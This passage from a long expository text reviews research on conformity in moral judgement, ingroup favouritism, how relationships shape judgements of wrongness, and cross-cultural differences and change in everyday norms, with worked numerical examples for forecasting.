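Young children show the same pattern. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested 132 preschoolers, averaging just under four years old, before and after they watched two other children give wrong answers. The preschoolers conformed on questions about lines, conventions and morals, but most on conventions.

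Adults also differ in how much they see an issue as a moral one. Capuano and Chekroun describe a 2012 experiment by Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, in which 170 students discussed torture in an online chat where the majority disagreed with them. Students who held their view as a moral conviction, seeing it as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference, resisted the majority more, both in public and in private. The experiment did not assign these convictions at random, so students with strong convictions may also have known more about torture or thought about it longer, and either would make them harder to sway.

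People may put up little resistance to a group even when the issue is moral. In another experiment in the same review, by Goodmon and colleagues (2020), 83 percent of 179 students went along at least once with a group that chose an excessively harsh or lenient punishment for sexual harassment. This figure includes students who gave in only once, so it makes conformity look more common than it was. By the same measure, about three quarters of Asch's participants conformed, although they resisted the group in nearly two thirds of their answers.

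### Agreeing aloud and changing one's mind

Asch interviewed his participants afterwards. Some of those who gave in had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along so as not to spoil his results, or to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. Both kinds of participant gave the same answers, so we cannot tell from the error rate alone how many had changed their minds. The same limitation applies to the political questions in Bern and the dilemmas on the video calls, where participants answered only aloud.

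Several designs can separate public agreement from changed belief:

| What the researcher does | If people only agree in public | If they change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Lets some people answer where the group cannot hear | Only those within earshot conform | Both conform |
| Asks again in private once the group has gone | They return to their earlier view | They keep the new one |
| Asks about the reasons behind the judgement | The reasons stay the same | The reasons change too |

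In the second design, participants who have just taken a position in public may repeat it in private to be consistent. It helps if some participants hear the group's answers but never give their own in front of the group.

*The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior* (Lee and Song, 2024) used the first design with three-year-olds in South Korea. The children saw pictures of a child helping or sharing and said whether this was okay. Three adults in a video then said it was not okay, and the children answered again while two silent adults sat nearby. The children gave the wrong answer 40 percent of the time when these two adults had headphones around their necks, and 7 percent of the time when the adults wore the headphones and so could not hear. The children therefore seem to have kept their own view and hidden it from listeners. But each condition had only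 15 children. The experimenter could also hear them throughout, so some of the remaining wrong answers may have been given out of politeness too.

When adults conform, some of the change in their opinions is genuine. The students who discussed torture conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they gave afterwards. Capuano and Chekroun also describe a mock jury experiment by Garcia and colleagues (2021), in which 241 students voted before and after a debate. Changes in how the students assessed the evidence explained only part of the change in their votes.

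Recording each person's opinion before showing them the group's makes it possible to see who changed their mind. Bostyn and Roets asked only for judgements made after people saw the percentages, so they could compare group averages but not track individual changes. Hennig and Rebholz (2022), in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, therefore planned to have 720 people judge the same ten dilemmas both before and after seeing invented percentages. This design can show whether a shift comes from many people changing their answers slightly or a few reversing them, but not whether they believe their second answer.

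### Treating what is common as what is right

People's moral judgements can also change when nobody states an opinion. In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments that varied how common selfish and altruistic behaviour was. Participants judged both kinds more moral and less deserving of punishment when they were common than when they were rare. Going early at the traffic light also seemed less inappropriate to people who had watched others do it.

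People's conduct carries some information about what they think is right, though a common practice can still be wrong, as slavery was. Suppose someone thinks an act is equally likely to be acceptable or wrong. If it is acceptable, 80 percent of people would do it, and if it is wrong, 60 percent would do it anyway because they benefit. After seeing one person do it, she should raise her estimate that it is acceptable from 50 to 57 percent, since 80/(80 + 60) = 0.57. If she sees three people decide independently to do it, the estimate should rise to 70 percent. If the second and third merely copied the first, it should stay at 57 percent.

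The inference therefore goes wrong when people forget how tempting the act is, or treat those who are copying others as independent evidence. It is especially weak for selfish acts, which people have a reason to commit even if they disapprove of them.

How common an act is sometimes directly affects how right or wrong it is. When everybody drives on the right, driving on the left becomes dangerous, and when nobody else contributes to a common project, a lone contributor may achieve little while bearing the whole burden. Common wrongdoing can also make an offender less blameworthy without making the act any better, as when a clerk takes bribes in an office where refusing them would cost him his job. Someone who punishes him less severely may still think bribery is as wrong as she did before.

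These reasons fit selfish conduct better than altruism. Lindström and colleagues' participants judged altruism to be less moral when it was rare, although one might expect more praise for a person who makes the same sacrifice when nobody else does. Their judgement is hard to justify by what the giver sacrificed or whom the act helped, and it suggests that people sometimes mistake unusual behaviour for wrong behaviour.

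## Allowing for group membership and relationships

Most of the people in the experiments so far were strangers to one another, and nothing marked them as friends or opponents. In ordinary life, people usually know something about the other person, such as whether she is a colleague, a compatriot, a sister or a supporter of a rival team. This can affect whether they help her, how harshly they judge her when she does wrong, and whether they follow her example. Each of these effects needs a separate prediction, because people who are generous to their own group do not always judge its wrongdoers leniently.

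### Favouring a group that means nothing

Real groups come with friendships, old quarrels and shared interests, any of which could explain why members favour one another. Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel therefore created groups that had none of these. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky.
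2. The experimenters told each participant privately which group he was in, for example the "overestimators" or the "Klee group". They claimed to go by his answers but actually assigned him at random.
3. Nobody learned who else was in which group.
4. Each participant then divided money between other participants, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He could not give any to himself.

Participants could not choose just any amounts. They had to pick one pair of amounts from a fixed list, and the lists forced them to show what they cared about. Here are three options that such a list might contain:

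| Own group's member gets | Other group's member gets | What the option favours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | The largest lead for one's own group |
| 13 | 13 | Equality |
| 19 | 25 | The most money for one's own group, and the most in total |

Someone who only wanted his group to do well would choose the last option. The first option gives his own group's member 12 fewer units, and its only advantage is that this member gets more than the other person. Tajfel's participants consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the combined total.

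Ingroup favouritism varies with how experimenters present the groups. In a meta-analysis cited by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, Pechar and Kranton found more favouritism when participants thought they had chosen their group or shared its fate, and less when the experimenters emphasised equality. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found some favouritism in every country they studied, to varying degrees.

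*Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that people normally divide things according to need, merit or past favours, and that Tajfel removed all of these from his experiments. Participants with only a group label to go on may use it because they assume the experimenter wants them to. This is a good reason not to expect an effect of the same size in a workplace or on the street, but a weaker reason to doubt that labels matter at all, since people also favour their own group in games where an equal or selfish choice is just as easy.

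### How much favouritism to expect

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined studies in which participants had to give something up to help someone. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group than with outsiders. If behaviour follows a bell curve, about 63 percent of people give a member of their own group at least as much as the median person gives an outsider.

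The largest single test concerns nationality. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), 18,411 people played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma online. Each person had 10 units and decided how many to give to a partner, for whom every unit doubled in value. Two people who gave everything would each end up with 20 units, instead of the 10 they would each keep if neither gave anything. Everyone made 12 such decisions, each with a new partner from their own country, another country, or a country that the experimenters did not reveal.

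People gave about 41 percent of their units on average, and they gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. The overall difference was 0.22 standard deviations, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. Favouritism varied far more between people in the same country (standard deviation 1.25) than between countries (0.13), so a person's country predicts little about how strongly they favour compatriots.

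In most countries the units were hypothetical, which is a weakness. But the researchers paid a random part of the sample in Brazil, India and Poland, and found no significant difference in cooperation or favouritism between paid and unpaid participants.

For games like this one, where each player's earnings depend on the other player, Balliet and colleagues report a larger average of 0.42. Nationality may have a smaller effect because a nation is too big a group to inspire much loyalty. Romano and colleagues also compared compatriots with a combined group of foreigners and unidentified strangers, which could change the result. Published averages tend to be too high, as the corrected figures for norm messages showed. For a new case involving nationality, 0.2 is the safer assumption, and it would raise 50 percent to about 58 percent.

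People do not treat all outsiders alike, however. According to the University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026), a study across 25 nations found that people shared more with foreigners whom they saw as similar to themselves. This is compatible with Romano and colleagues' finding that cultural distance had no effect on favouritism, because they tested whether culturally distant nations differ in how much they favour their own people. A Dutch and a Japanese participant could favour their compatriots to the same degree and still each prefer some foreigners to others.

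### Liking one's group or expecting something back

*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) distinguishes two explanations for why people favour their own group. They may care more about their own group's welfare, perhaps because the group is part of how they see themselves. Or they may care about everybody equally but find it worthwhile to cooperate with their own group because they expect better treatment from it.

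Expectations alone can produce a good deal of favouritism. Suppose a woman gives 80 percent of whatever she expects to receive, like the conditional cooperators in the public goods game. If she expects 5 units from a compatriot and 4 from a foreigner, she gives 4 to the compatriot and 3.2 to the foreigner. The compatriot gets a quarter more, even though she has no special liking for compatriots.

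If she knows that her partner is a compatriot but he knows nothing about her, he has no reason to treat her as a compatriot. She should therefore expect 4 units from him, as from anyone else, and give him 3.2. If she favoured him because she likes her compatriots, his not knowing would not affect how much she gives.

Balliet and colleagues found more favouritism when both partners knew they belonged to the same group than when only one did, so the expectation of getting something in return explains part of the favouritism. They also found more favouritism when the partners chose at the same time than when one chose after the other. This is consistent with the same explanation, because the partner who chooses second has already seen what the other did and doesn't have to guess it from the other's group.

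Participants in Tajfel's experiments could not pay themselves, but as the psychologist Jaap Rabbie and his colleagues pointed out, each would receive money from the others. A participant might therefore favour his own group because he expected its members to do the same for him. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* describes a test in which Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn told participants that the other group had favoured them in earlier rounds. These participants stopped favouring their own group.

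Yet favouritism persists when no return is possible. Balliet and colleagues found an effect of 0.19 in dictator games and similar tasks, compared with 0.42 in games where players depend on each other. This suggests that a little under half of the favouritism in the second kind of game comes from liking, or from a feeling of owing one's own group something. The split is rough because the two figures come from different studies.

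Concern for reputation seems to explain little of people's favouritism towards compatriots. If people helped compatriots to look good among them, they should favour them more when their decisions are public. Romano and colleagues told participants that half of their decisions would appear online under a pseudonym. This made people more generous to everyone but left favouritism about the same. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) had already found that concern for reputation increases cooperation with both the in-group and the out-group. Decisions posted under a pseudonym are only weakly public, though, and people may worry more about what their neighbours will hear.

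Balliet's team and Romano's both conclude that people mainly want to benefit their own group and seldom want to harm the other. But participants in the 42-nation study had no way to harm anyone, which makes the finding about harm less informative than it sounds. Everett and colleagues describe a game in which players can harm the other group. They can pay into a pool that benefits only their own group, or into a second pool that benefits their group equally and also takes money from the rival group. Only people who want the rivals to lose money have a reason to choose the second pool.

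### Judging one's own offenders

In Valdesolo and DeSteno's *Moral Hypocrisy* (2007), participants watched someone divide two tasks, one short and easy and the other long and tedious, between himself and another person. He could have let chance decide, but he took the easy one. Participants judged this fairer if they thought he belonged to their own group, which the experimenters had only just created. In that case, they judged him about as leniently as other participants judged themselves after making the same choice.

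*Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006) reports an experiment on punishment with two tribes in Papua New Guinea. One person divided money with another, and a third could then pay to reduce the first person's earnings. The third person punished selfish divisions much more severely when the victim came from his own tribe, whichever tribe the offender belonged to. Offenders also expected leniency when the punisher came from their own tribe, and they behaved more selfishly in that case.

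Other research finds that people judge unlikeable members of their own group more harshly than unlikeable outsiders. In a 1988 study, Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens asked Belgian students to rate likeable and unlikeable people who were either Belgian or North African. The students rated the likeable Belgians above the likeable North Africans, but the unlikeable Belgians below the unlikeable North Africans. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect. One explanation is that a bad member embarrasses the group, and the others reject him to protect its reputation.

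These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Valdesolo and DeSteno asked participants whether an act was fair, while Marques and colleagues asked them what they thought of a person. For example, a football supporter may insist that his team's player committed no foul, then be angrier with him than with any opponent once a replay shows that he did.

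The replay matters because people need some room for doubt to be lenient. In mock trials that Kerr and colleagues reported in 1995, jurors were more lenient towards a defendant who resembled them when the evidence was weak, and sometimes harsher when it was strong. A juror who wants to spare someone like himself can decide that the defendant probably didn't do it if the evidence is weak, but would have to excuse the crime if it is strong.

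Concern for the victim may also explain some of the harshness toward in-group offenders. People often wrong those close to them, so the victim is often in the same group. A village may punish its own thieves severely because they rob other villagers. To distinguish this concern from anger at a disloyal member, researchers have to vary the offender's group and the victim's group separately, as Bernhard and colleagues did.

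Their finding about victims has the best support, since Goette, Huffman and Meier found a similar pattern in the Swiss Army, a very different population. People do seem to be more lenient towards offenders from their own group, but only slightly. A 2005 meta-analysis of mock-jury studies by Mitchell and colleagues found that jurors were slightly more likely to convict defendants of another race, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. That would raise a conviction rate of 50 percent to about 54 percent. Psychologists have found the black sheep effect repeatedly, but mostly in ratings of how likeable someone is, so it is a poor basis for predicting fines or prison sentences.

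People will therefore probably punish more when the victim belongs to their group. They will probably also slightly favour offenders from their group while the facts are in dispute, but stop doing so once guilt is clear and the group's reputation is at stake.

### Following the example of one's own group

In Asch's line-matching experiments, participants knew nothing in particular about the people who gave the wrong answers. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, repeated the task with 50 psychology students and told each of them that the other three people in the room studied either psychology or ancient history. The three were confederates, who gave the same wrong answer in 9 of 18 rounds. About half of the students answered aloud, and the rest wrote their answers on a score sheet that the confederates could not see.

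A teaching summary titled *Abrams et al (1990)* gives the average number of wrong answers out of nine, from which the percentages follow:

| | Answered aloud | Answered in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow psychology students | 5.23 (58%) | 3.00 (33%) |
| Ancient history students | 0.75 (8%) | 2.33 (26%) |

Across all four conditions the students went along with the group 32 percent of the time, close to Asch's own figure. That average hides a sevenfold difference between the two groups among students who answered aloud. (It is not a baseline for people who know nothing about the others, because the experiment had no such condition.)

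When students answered in writing, the difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant. With only about a dozen students in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the comparison suggests that students trusted historians' eyesight nearly as much as psychologists'. The group mostly affected what they were willing to say in front of it. They agreed more often in front of fellow psychologists than in writing, and less often in front of historians.

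Pressure from an audience to fit in does not easily explain why the students agreed with the historians less in public. The students may have wanted to show that they were not like the historians. Or they may have trusted their own eyes more, since Abrams and colleagues report that participants became less uncertain when they disagreed with historians than when they disagreed with fellow psychologists. But greater confidence should also have reduced wrong answers in writing, so the students' wish to distance themselves from the historians seems the better explanation.

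In another of their experiments, participants judged how far a point of light moved in a dark room. The light was still, so they could only guess. The more the experimenters stressed that the confederates belonged to a different category from the participants, the less the confederates influenced these judgements. Group membership can therefore matter even when people are looking for information, at least when they have little other evidence.

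A majority's influence can therefore vary greatly depending on who is in it and who is listening. A campaign that shows rival supporters recycling might do nothing, or might even put people off recycling where their friends can see them. A secret ballot should reduce how much it matters who is in the majority. However, the participants were psychology students judging lines, and they might care more about which side they seem to be on if the question were a moral one.

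### What people owe a partner, a boss or a roommate

Group labels sort people into insiders and outsiders. Most moral life takes place among people who are all insiders in some sense, but who owe one another different things. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, asked 423 Americans what 20 common relationships ought to provide. They distinguished four functions:

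- *Care*: helping according to need, without expecting a return.
- *Reciprocity*: fair exchange between equals.
- *Hierarchy*: coordination between people of unequal authority, where one directs and the other defers.
- *Mating*: finding and keeping a sexual partner.

The average ratings, where negative numbers mean that a relationship should *not* serve the function, differ greatly:

| | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
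|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |
| Roommates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |

(The −14 follows from the average Earp and colleagues report for romantic partners across all four functions.) Siblings are in a cluster of family relationships in which care matters most, while roommates are grouped with strangers, customers and sellers, who mainly owe one another a fair exchange.

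Another 1,320 Americans then rated how wrong 12 everyday acts would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each considered only one relationship, and none had heard of the four functions. The researchers predicted that an act would seem worse the more it damaged something the relationship ought to provide.

A panel of judges rated walking away from someone who is crying as one of the acts that most damage care. Americans expect 84 more points of care between romantic partners than between boss and employee. In one of the researchers' models, each additional point of expectation goes with another 0.10 to 0.15 points of wrongness, so walking away should seem about 8 to 13 points worse between partners. Americans expect more deference at work, however, with 85 points between boss and employee and −4 between roommates, so refusing a reasonable order should seem 9 to 13 points worse from an employee than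 from a roommate.

These differences are modest, and the calculation is rough because the model fits a single slope to all four functions. But it shows why closeness alone is a bad guide to these judgements. If people judged every wrong more harshly between those who are close, they would judge it worse to refuse an order from one's girlfriend than from one's boss. Earp and colleagues tested whether social closeness, mutual dependence and genetic relatedness predicted the judgements, and none did so reliably.

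What people expect of a relationship did predict their moral judgements. Together with how common each act was and how many functions it damaged, these expectations accounted for 63 percent of the variation in average judgements. Expectations alone accounted for 30 percent, while how common the acts were accounted for only 8 percent. People also judged an act more harshly if it damaged several functions. The original article described this result wrongly, and *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) corrected it.

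The approach failed for reciprocity. Pairs of relationships with similar expectations about reciprocity did not produce similar judgements when someone violated those expectations. Earp and colleagues suspect that the word covers two different things: keeping count of what is owed, as a shopkeeper does, and helping whoever needs it at the time, as friends do. Friends would find it insulting to keep count, so repaying a friend's dinner with cash the next morning would offend them, even though it meets the shopkeeper's standard.

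All the participants were American, so their ratings may not hold in other societies. For a particular case, it is better to ask local people what the relationship should provide and then ask which of those things the act damages.

### When favouring someone is a duty

A mother who feeds her own child before a stranger's is favouring her child, but hardly anyone would call her biased. Earp and colleagues point out that people would blame a mother for failing to feed her child far more than they would blame a restaurant owner for turning away a customer who could not pay.

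The way people assign credit also shows that they treat such favouritism as a duty. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* cites findings that people may judge it gravely wrong not to help a relative, yet give more credit for helping a stranger. People generally give little praise for fulfilling a duty, such as paying rent, but blame those who fail to do so.

Some philosophers doubt that these feelings justify much. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that a person's distance from us makes no moral difference to whether we should save his life. On an impartial view like this, special care for one's own children is acceptable mainly because it has good results. Parents know what their children need, and children do badly when everyone is equally responsible for them. The same view implies that we should stop favouring our own where doing so causes more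 harm than good overall.

Bernard Williams thought that people should not need a general moral theory to justify favouring those they love. He imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If the man first has to satisfy himself that it is morally permissible to prefer his wife, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". On this view a marriage or a friendship is itself a reason to act, and someone who needed a general theory to justify acting on it would be a poor husband or friend.

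The impartial view does not easily explain why a wife should feel let down by a husband who tossed a coin. But if relationships are reasons in themselves, it is hard to say where those reasons stop, since people have also defended nepotism and racial preference by appealing to loyalty. A widely shared expectation does not prove that there is a duty either. Earp and colleagues' participants judged acts such as refusing sex to be closer to "very wrong" than to "not at all wrong" only when the people involved were romantic partners. Those judgements help predict whom the participants will blame, but they do not show that anyone owes a partner sex.

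A father who saves his own child first will normally accept another father doing the same when the roles are reversed, even though his own child might then have to wait. By contrast, the participants who excused an unfair choice by a member of their own group but condemned it in the other group were holding everyone else to a stricter standard than themselves, which is bias even if loyalty is a virtue.

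Reversal does not identify every case of wrongful favouritism. An official who gives a public job to his cousin may sincerely think that every official should do the same. This is still wrong, because the job is not his to give and the applicants he passes over were entitled to a fair hearing. He is free to spend his own savings on his cousin, and many people would think less of him if he refused a cousin in need. Favouritism towards compatriots is harder to classify. Citizens pay for common institutions and may owe one another something in return, but most of them never chose their country, and foreigners never agreed to be left out.

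## Allowing for differences between societies and for change

A forecaster who applies a finding from one society to another can go wrong because the content of norms, their strictness and people's response to others can each vary separately. For example, a traveller who eats a sandwich on a bus abroad may find that the locals object to eating on buses when people at home do not. The locals may instead have the same rule but shout at offenders where people at home would frown. Or the traveller may see other passengers eating and take more notice of this than a local would.

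### What people frown on in 90 societies

The best evidence on content comes from Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. For their Global Study of Everyday Norms, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do 15 ordinary things, such as singing, arguing or flirting, in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library or a party. Some participants also said what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved. The researchers then compared the answers from more and less individualistic societies:

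| Main problem | Example | Correlation between the two groups of societies | Variation that depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 0.96 | 9% |
| It is inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 0.92 | 60% |
| It makes no sense | Reading a newspaper at the movies | 0.88 | 79% |

People in very different societies largely agree on what is wrong with a given act. Whether an act seems vulgar depends mostly on the act itself, but whether it seems inconsiderate or senseless depends more on where someone does it.

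These concerns also explain the ratings well. When a behaviour is less acceptable in one situation than in another, it usually seems more inconsiderate or senseless there (a correlation of −0.95). Part of this correlation comes from the method, since participants could also answer that nobody would disapprove and would naturally choose that answer for acceptable behaviour.

Societies differ more in how much weight they give each concern. Eriksson and colleagues measured this with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. A high score means that people put protecting individuals above loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each additional point was associated with ratings 0.28 points more permissive on a six-point scale, so the predicted difference between Ethiopia and Sweden is about 0.9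 points. The extra tolerance in high-scoring societies was greater for vulgar behaviour than for inconsiderate or odd behaviour.

Most participants were young, and at least half were students, so they may be more alike than other people in their societies are. The acts were also mundane. Agreement about singing at funerals does not imply agreement about abortion or divorce, and participants' acceptance of the latter two correlated closely with their society's score.

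### Strict and permissive societies

In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, Gelfand (2011) calls a society tight if it has many strong norms and tolerates little deviance, and loose if the opposite is true. Her team asked 6,823 people in 33 nations whether they agreed with six statements, such as that people in their country almost always comply with social norms. Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1. People in tighter nations also considered fewer behaviours acceptable in everyday situations (a correlation of 0.55).

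Gelfand proposes that societies facing war, disease, disasters or crowding need more coordination and so develop stricter rules. Tighter nations had historically faced more disasters and territorial threats. The most striking correlation, 0.77 between tightness and population density in 1500, probably rests on only about ten nations, judging by its P value of 0.01. Gelfand also warns that causes may run in both directions.

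Several researchers doubt that the six statements measure strictness at all. *Culture and National Well-Being* explains that participants describe their nation rather than themselves, and that critics think such descriptions reflect stereotypes. Minkov, Akaliyski and colleagues share this concern in *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness*. They argue that the measure overlaps with individualism, and report that some of the statements are unrelated to what people in the same countries say about themselves. In *A multi-country, multi-sector replication challenge to the validity of the cultural tightness-looseness measure*, another team found that the six statements did not form a single scale and that countries ranked differently than in 2011.

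Even with a perfect measure, we could infer little about an individual from their nationality, because only 13 percent of the variation in Gelfand's tightness ratings lies between nations.

*Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable evidence that people in tight societies respond more to news of what others do. The study tested three messages about climate norms with 16,089 people in 42 countries. One message corrected participants' guesses about how many of their compatriots consider climate change an emergency. It raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points out of 100 in loose countries and had no clear effect in tight ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but this difference did not survive a correction for the number of tests. A second message seemed to work better in tight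 countries, but that result was no more reliable, and the third showed no such difference.

The messages had small effects everywhere, so tightness had little to amplify. People in a strict society may also enforce existing rules without paying much attention to a newly announced majority opinion. Either way, a forecaster has no good reason to expect a norm message to have a larger effect in Singapore than in the Netherlands.

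### Corrupt countries and individual honesty

Widespread rule-breaking might also make people less honest when nobody is watching. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die in private and report the result. As in Rauhut's experiment, each report paid its face value, except that a six paid nothing. Honest reports would pay 2.5 on average, rising to 3.47 if everyone rolled twice and reported the better result.

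Gächter and Schulz ranked the countries by their levels of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003, when most participants were too young to have contributed to them. Reports averaged about 3.2 in the countries with less rule-breaking and 3.5 in those with more. Growing up among rule-breakers may therefore make people somewhat more willing to bend the truth. But the 23 countries also differ in many other ways, such as wealth, and researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up in them.

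The difference is also small. People in both groups of countries claimed more than honest reporting would produce, but far less than the maximum of 5. *What Deters Crime?* describes a die task in five countries, where the share of favourable reports ranged only from 56 percent in Portugal to 60 percent in the United States. A country's reputation for corruption is therefore a poor guide to whether one of its citizens will lie to a stranger. It may be a better guide to whether they will pay a bribe, because that depends on what they expect officials and other citizens to do.

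### A sacrifice in England and in China

*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) describes a comparison of 42 countries in which people everywhere ranked three versions of the trolley dilemma in the same order, from most to least acceptable. For example, people in every country thought it more acceptable to divert a runaway trolley towards one person than to push someone in front of it. But people in Eastern countries accepted the sacrifice less often than people in Western ones.

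Jiang and Harvey asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how likely they would be to act, and how many people out of 100 would find the action morally acceptable. The second question measures a normative expectation. Both groups were less willing to act than their estimates of others' approval would suggest. The two groups gave similar estimates of approval, but the Chinese participants were 0.28 standard deviations less willing to act. This difference appeared when acting meant flipping a switch but not when it meant pushing someone.

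The researchers suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about other people's opinions, but this alone does not explain the result. Suppose a woman's own inclination to act is 30 out of 100, and she thinks 50 people out of 100 would approve. If she gives both equal weight, her willingness is 40. If she gives others' approval three quarters of the weight, her willingness rises to 45. Caring more about approval should therefore bring people's willingness closer to the level of approval they perceive, but the Chinese participants' willingness was further from it.

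Jiang and Harvey's explanation works only if people fear blame more than they value approval. Someone who expects 50 of 100 people to approve also expects 50 to object, and may refuse to act because of the objectors. This is plausible but untested. The Chinese participants may have disapproved more themselves, but the researchers did not ask for participants' own views. The Chinese participants were also 13 years younger on average than the English participants. The gap between willingness and expected approval differed between the two groups, but the difference is only just statistically significant (P = 0.042).

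### Twenty years of slow change

Gelfand's team collected ratings of everyday behaviour between 2000 and 2003, and Eriksson and colleagues compared them with their own from 2023 and 2024. Across 22 societies and 12 behaviours, the old and new ratings were remarkably similar. The largest changes, in points on the six-point scale, were:

| Behaviour | Average change | Societies where it became more acceptable |
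|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

As the researchers had predicted, norms became very slightly more permissive overall but stricter for inconsiderate behaviour. They had also expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable, but it became less so. They suggest that people now see vulgarity as a kind of harm because it offends others. This explanation fits flirting better than cursing, their other example, because cursing became slightly more acceptable on average.

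### Changing the norm without changing minds

A social norm can change much faster than these ratings, because it depends on what people believe about one another. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the ruling. Afterwards, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed.

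Everyone lived through the ruling, so this survey had no comparison group, and the celebrations and news coverage may have mattered as much as the decision. Tankard and Paluck had therefore also run an experiment before the ruling. Participants who read that the court would probably rule in favour perceived more public support than those who read that it probably would not. In the experiment, their personal attitudes also became more favourable. The evidence that a ruling can change the perceived norm is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it leaves personal attitudes unchanged.

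If only 20 percent of people avoid meat, campaigners who announce this figure also tell everyone that eating meat is normal. Some campaigners therefore say that the practice is growing, which gives people a reason to expect that more others will adopt it. *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026) combined 79 studies of such messages about environmental behaviour and found correlations of only 0.03 to 0.10. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of this size would raise a rate of 50 percent to between 52 and 58 percent. Messages worked better when they mentioned both what people do and what they approve of, and when they described change over a short period. In Acierno and colleagues' experiment, a message of this kind increased willingness to share climate information by about 7 percentage points, but did not make people more willing to do a tedious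 task that paid for planting trees.

### Committed minorities

A minority who refuse to follow a convention can sometimes overturn it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, members met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The new name took over when confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more, and failed to spread when there were fewer.

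An example with invented numbers shows why a quarter can be enough. Suppose everyone remembers their last five partners and uses whichever name at least three of them used. If 25 percent of the group always use the new name, about 10 percent of the others will by chance have met at least three of these people, and will switch. The new name is now more common, so 20 percent of the others use it in the next round, then 32, 48 and 70 percent, and soon nearly everyone. If only 15 percent always use the new name, just 3 percent of the others switch at first, and that share levels off at about 6 percent.

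The minority has to be larger when people remember more, because a run of chance meetings then matters less. The threshold of a quarter therefore applies to this game and is not a general law.

It was also unusually easy to shift the players in this game to a new name, because neither name was better, nobody had a moral objection to switching, and everyone wanted to match. In the terms used here, the participants had a convention and not a social norm. They also had nearly the same threshold for switching, since each did best by using whatever name most partners used.

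At the traffic light, people's thresholds varied widely, and many people ignored what others did altogether. Under the line fitted to their answers, 25 + 0.34 × believed compliance, compliance settles near 38 percent. If 15 percent of the population became committed to waiting and the rest continued to follow the line, compliance would settle at about 51 percent, or about 59 percent if 25 percent were committed. A committed minority would still raise compliance, but there would be no sudden change at any particular size.

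### How old or distant a measurement can be

For everyday behaviour, an old measurement is often good enough. In a given society, the rating of a behaviour typically moved by about 0.4 points over 20 years, an estimate that combines the averages and the variation between societies in Eriksson and colleagues' data. Some of this movement is chance, because the two surveys used different people. An act rated 1.5 points below the middle of the scale in 2003 is probably still unacceptable, but one rated 0.2 points above the middle may well have fallen below it, so a forecaster should remeasure such borderline acts first.

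A survey's country can matter more than its age. The predicted gap of 0.9 points between Ethiopia and Sweden is about twice the typical change over two decades, so a 20-year-old Swedish survey is probably a better guide to how Swedes judge singing on a bus than a new survey from Ethiopia. The difference between societies with similar values may be small enough to ignore.

These margins do not apply to expectations, which can shift within weeks of a court ruling, or as soon as people learn the true figure, as in Saudi Arabia. A forecaster should measure expectations again after a new law, an epidemic, a scandal or a widely reported poll, even if the last survey is a few months old. For new technology, there may be no earlier measurement. Gelfand's team did not ask about using a mobile phone, and Eriksson and colleagues had to add it to the list.

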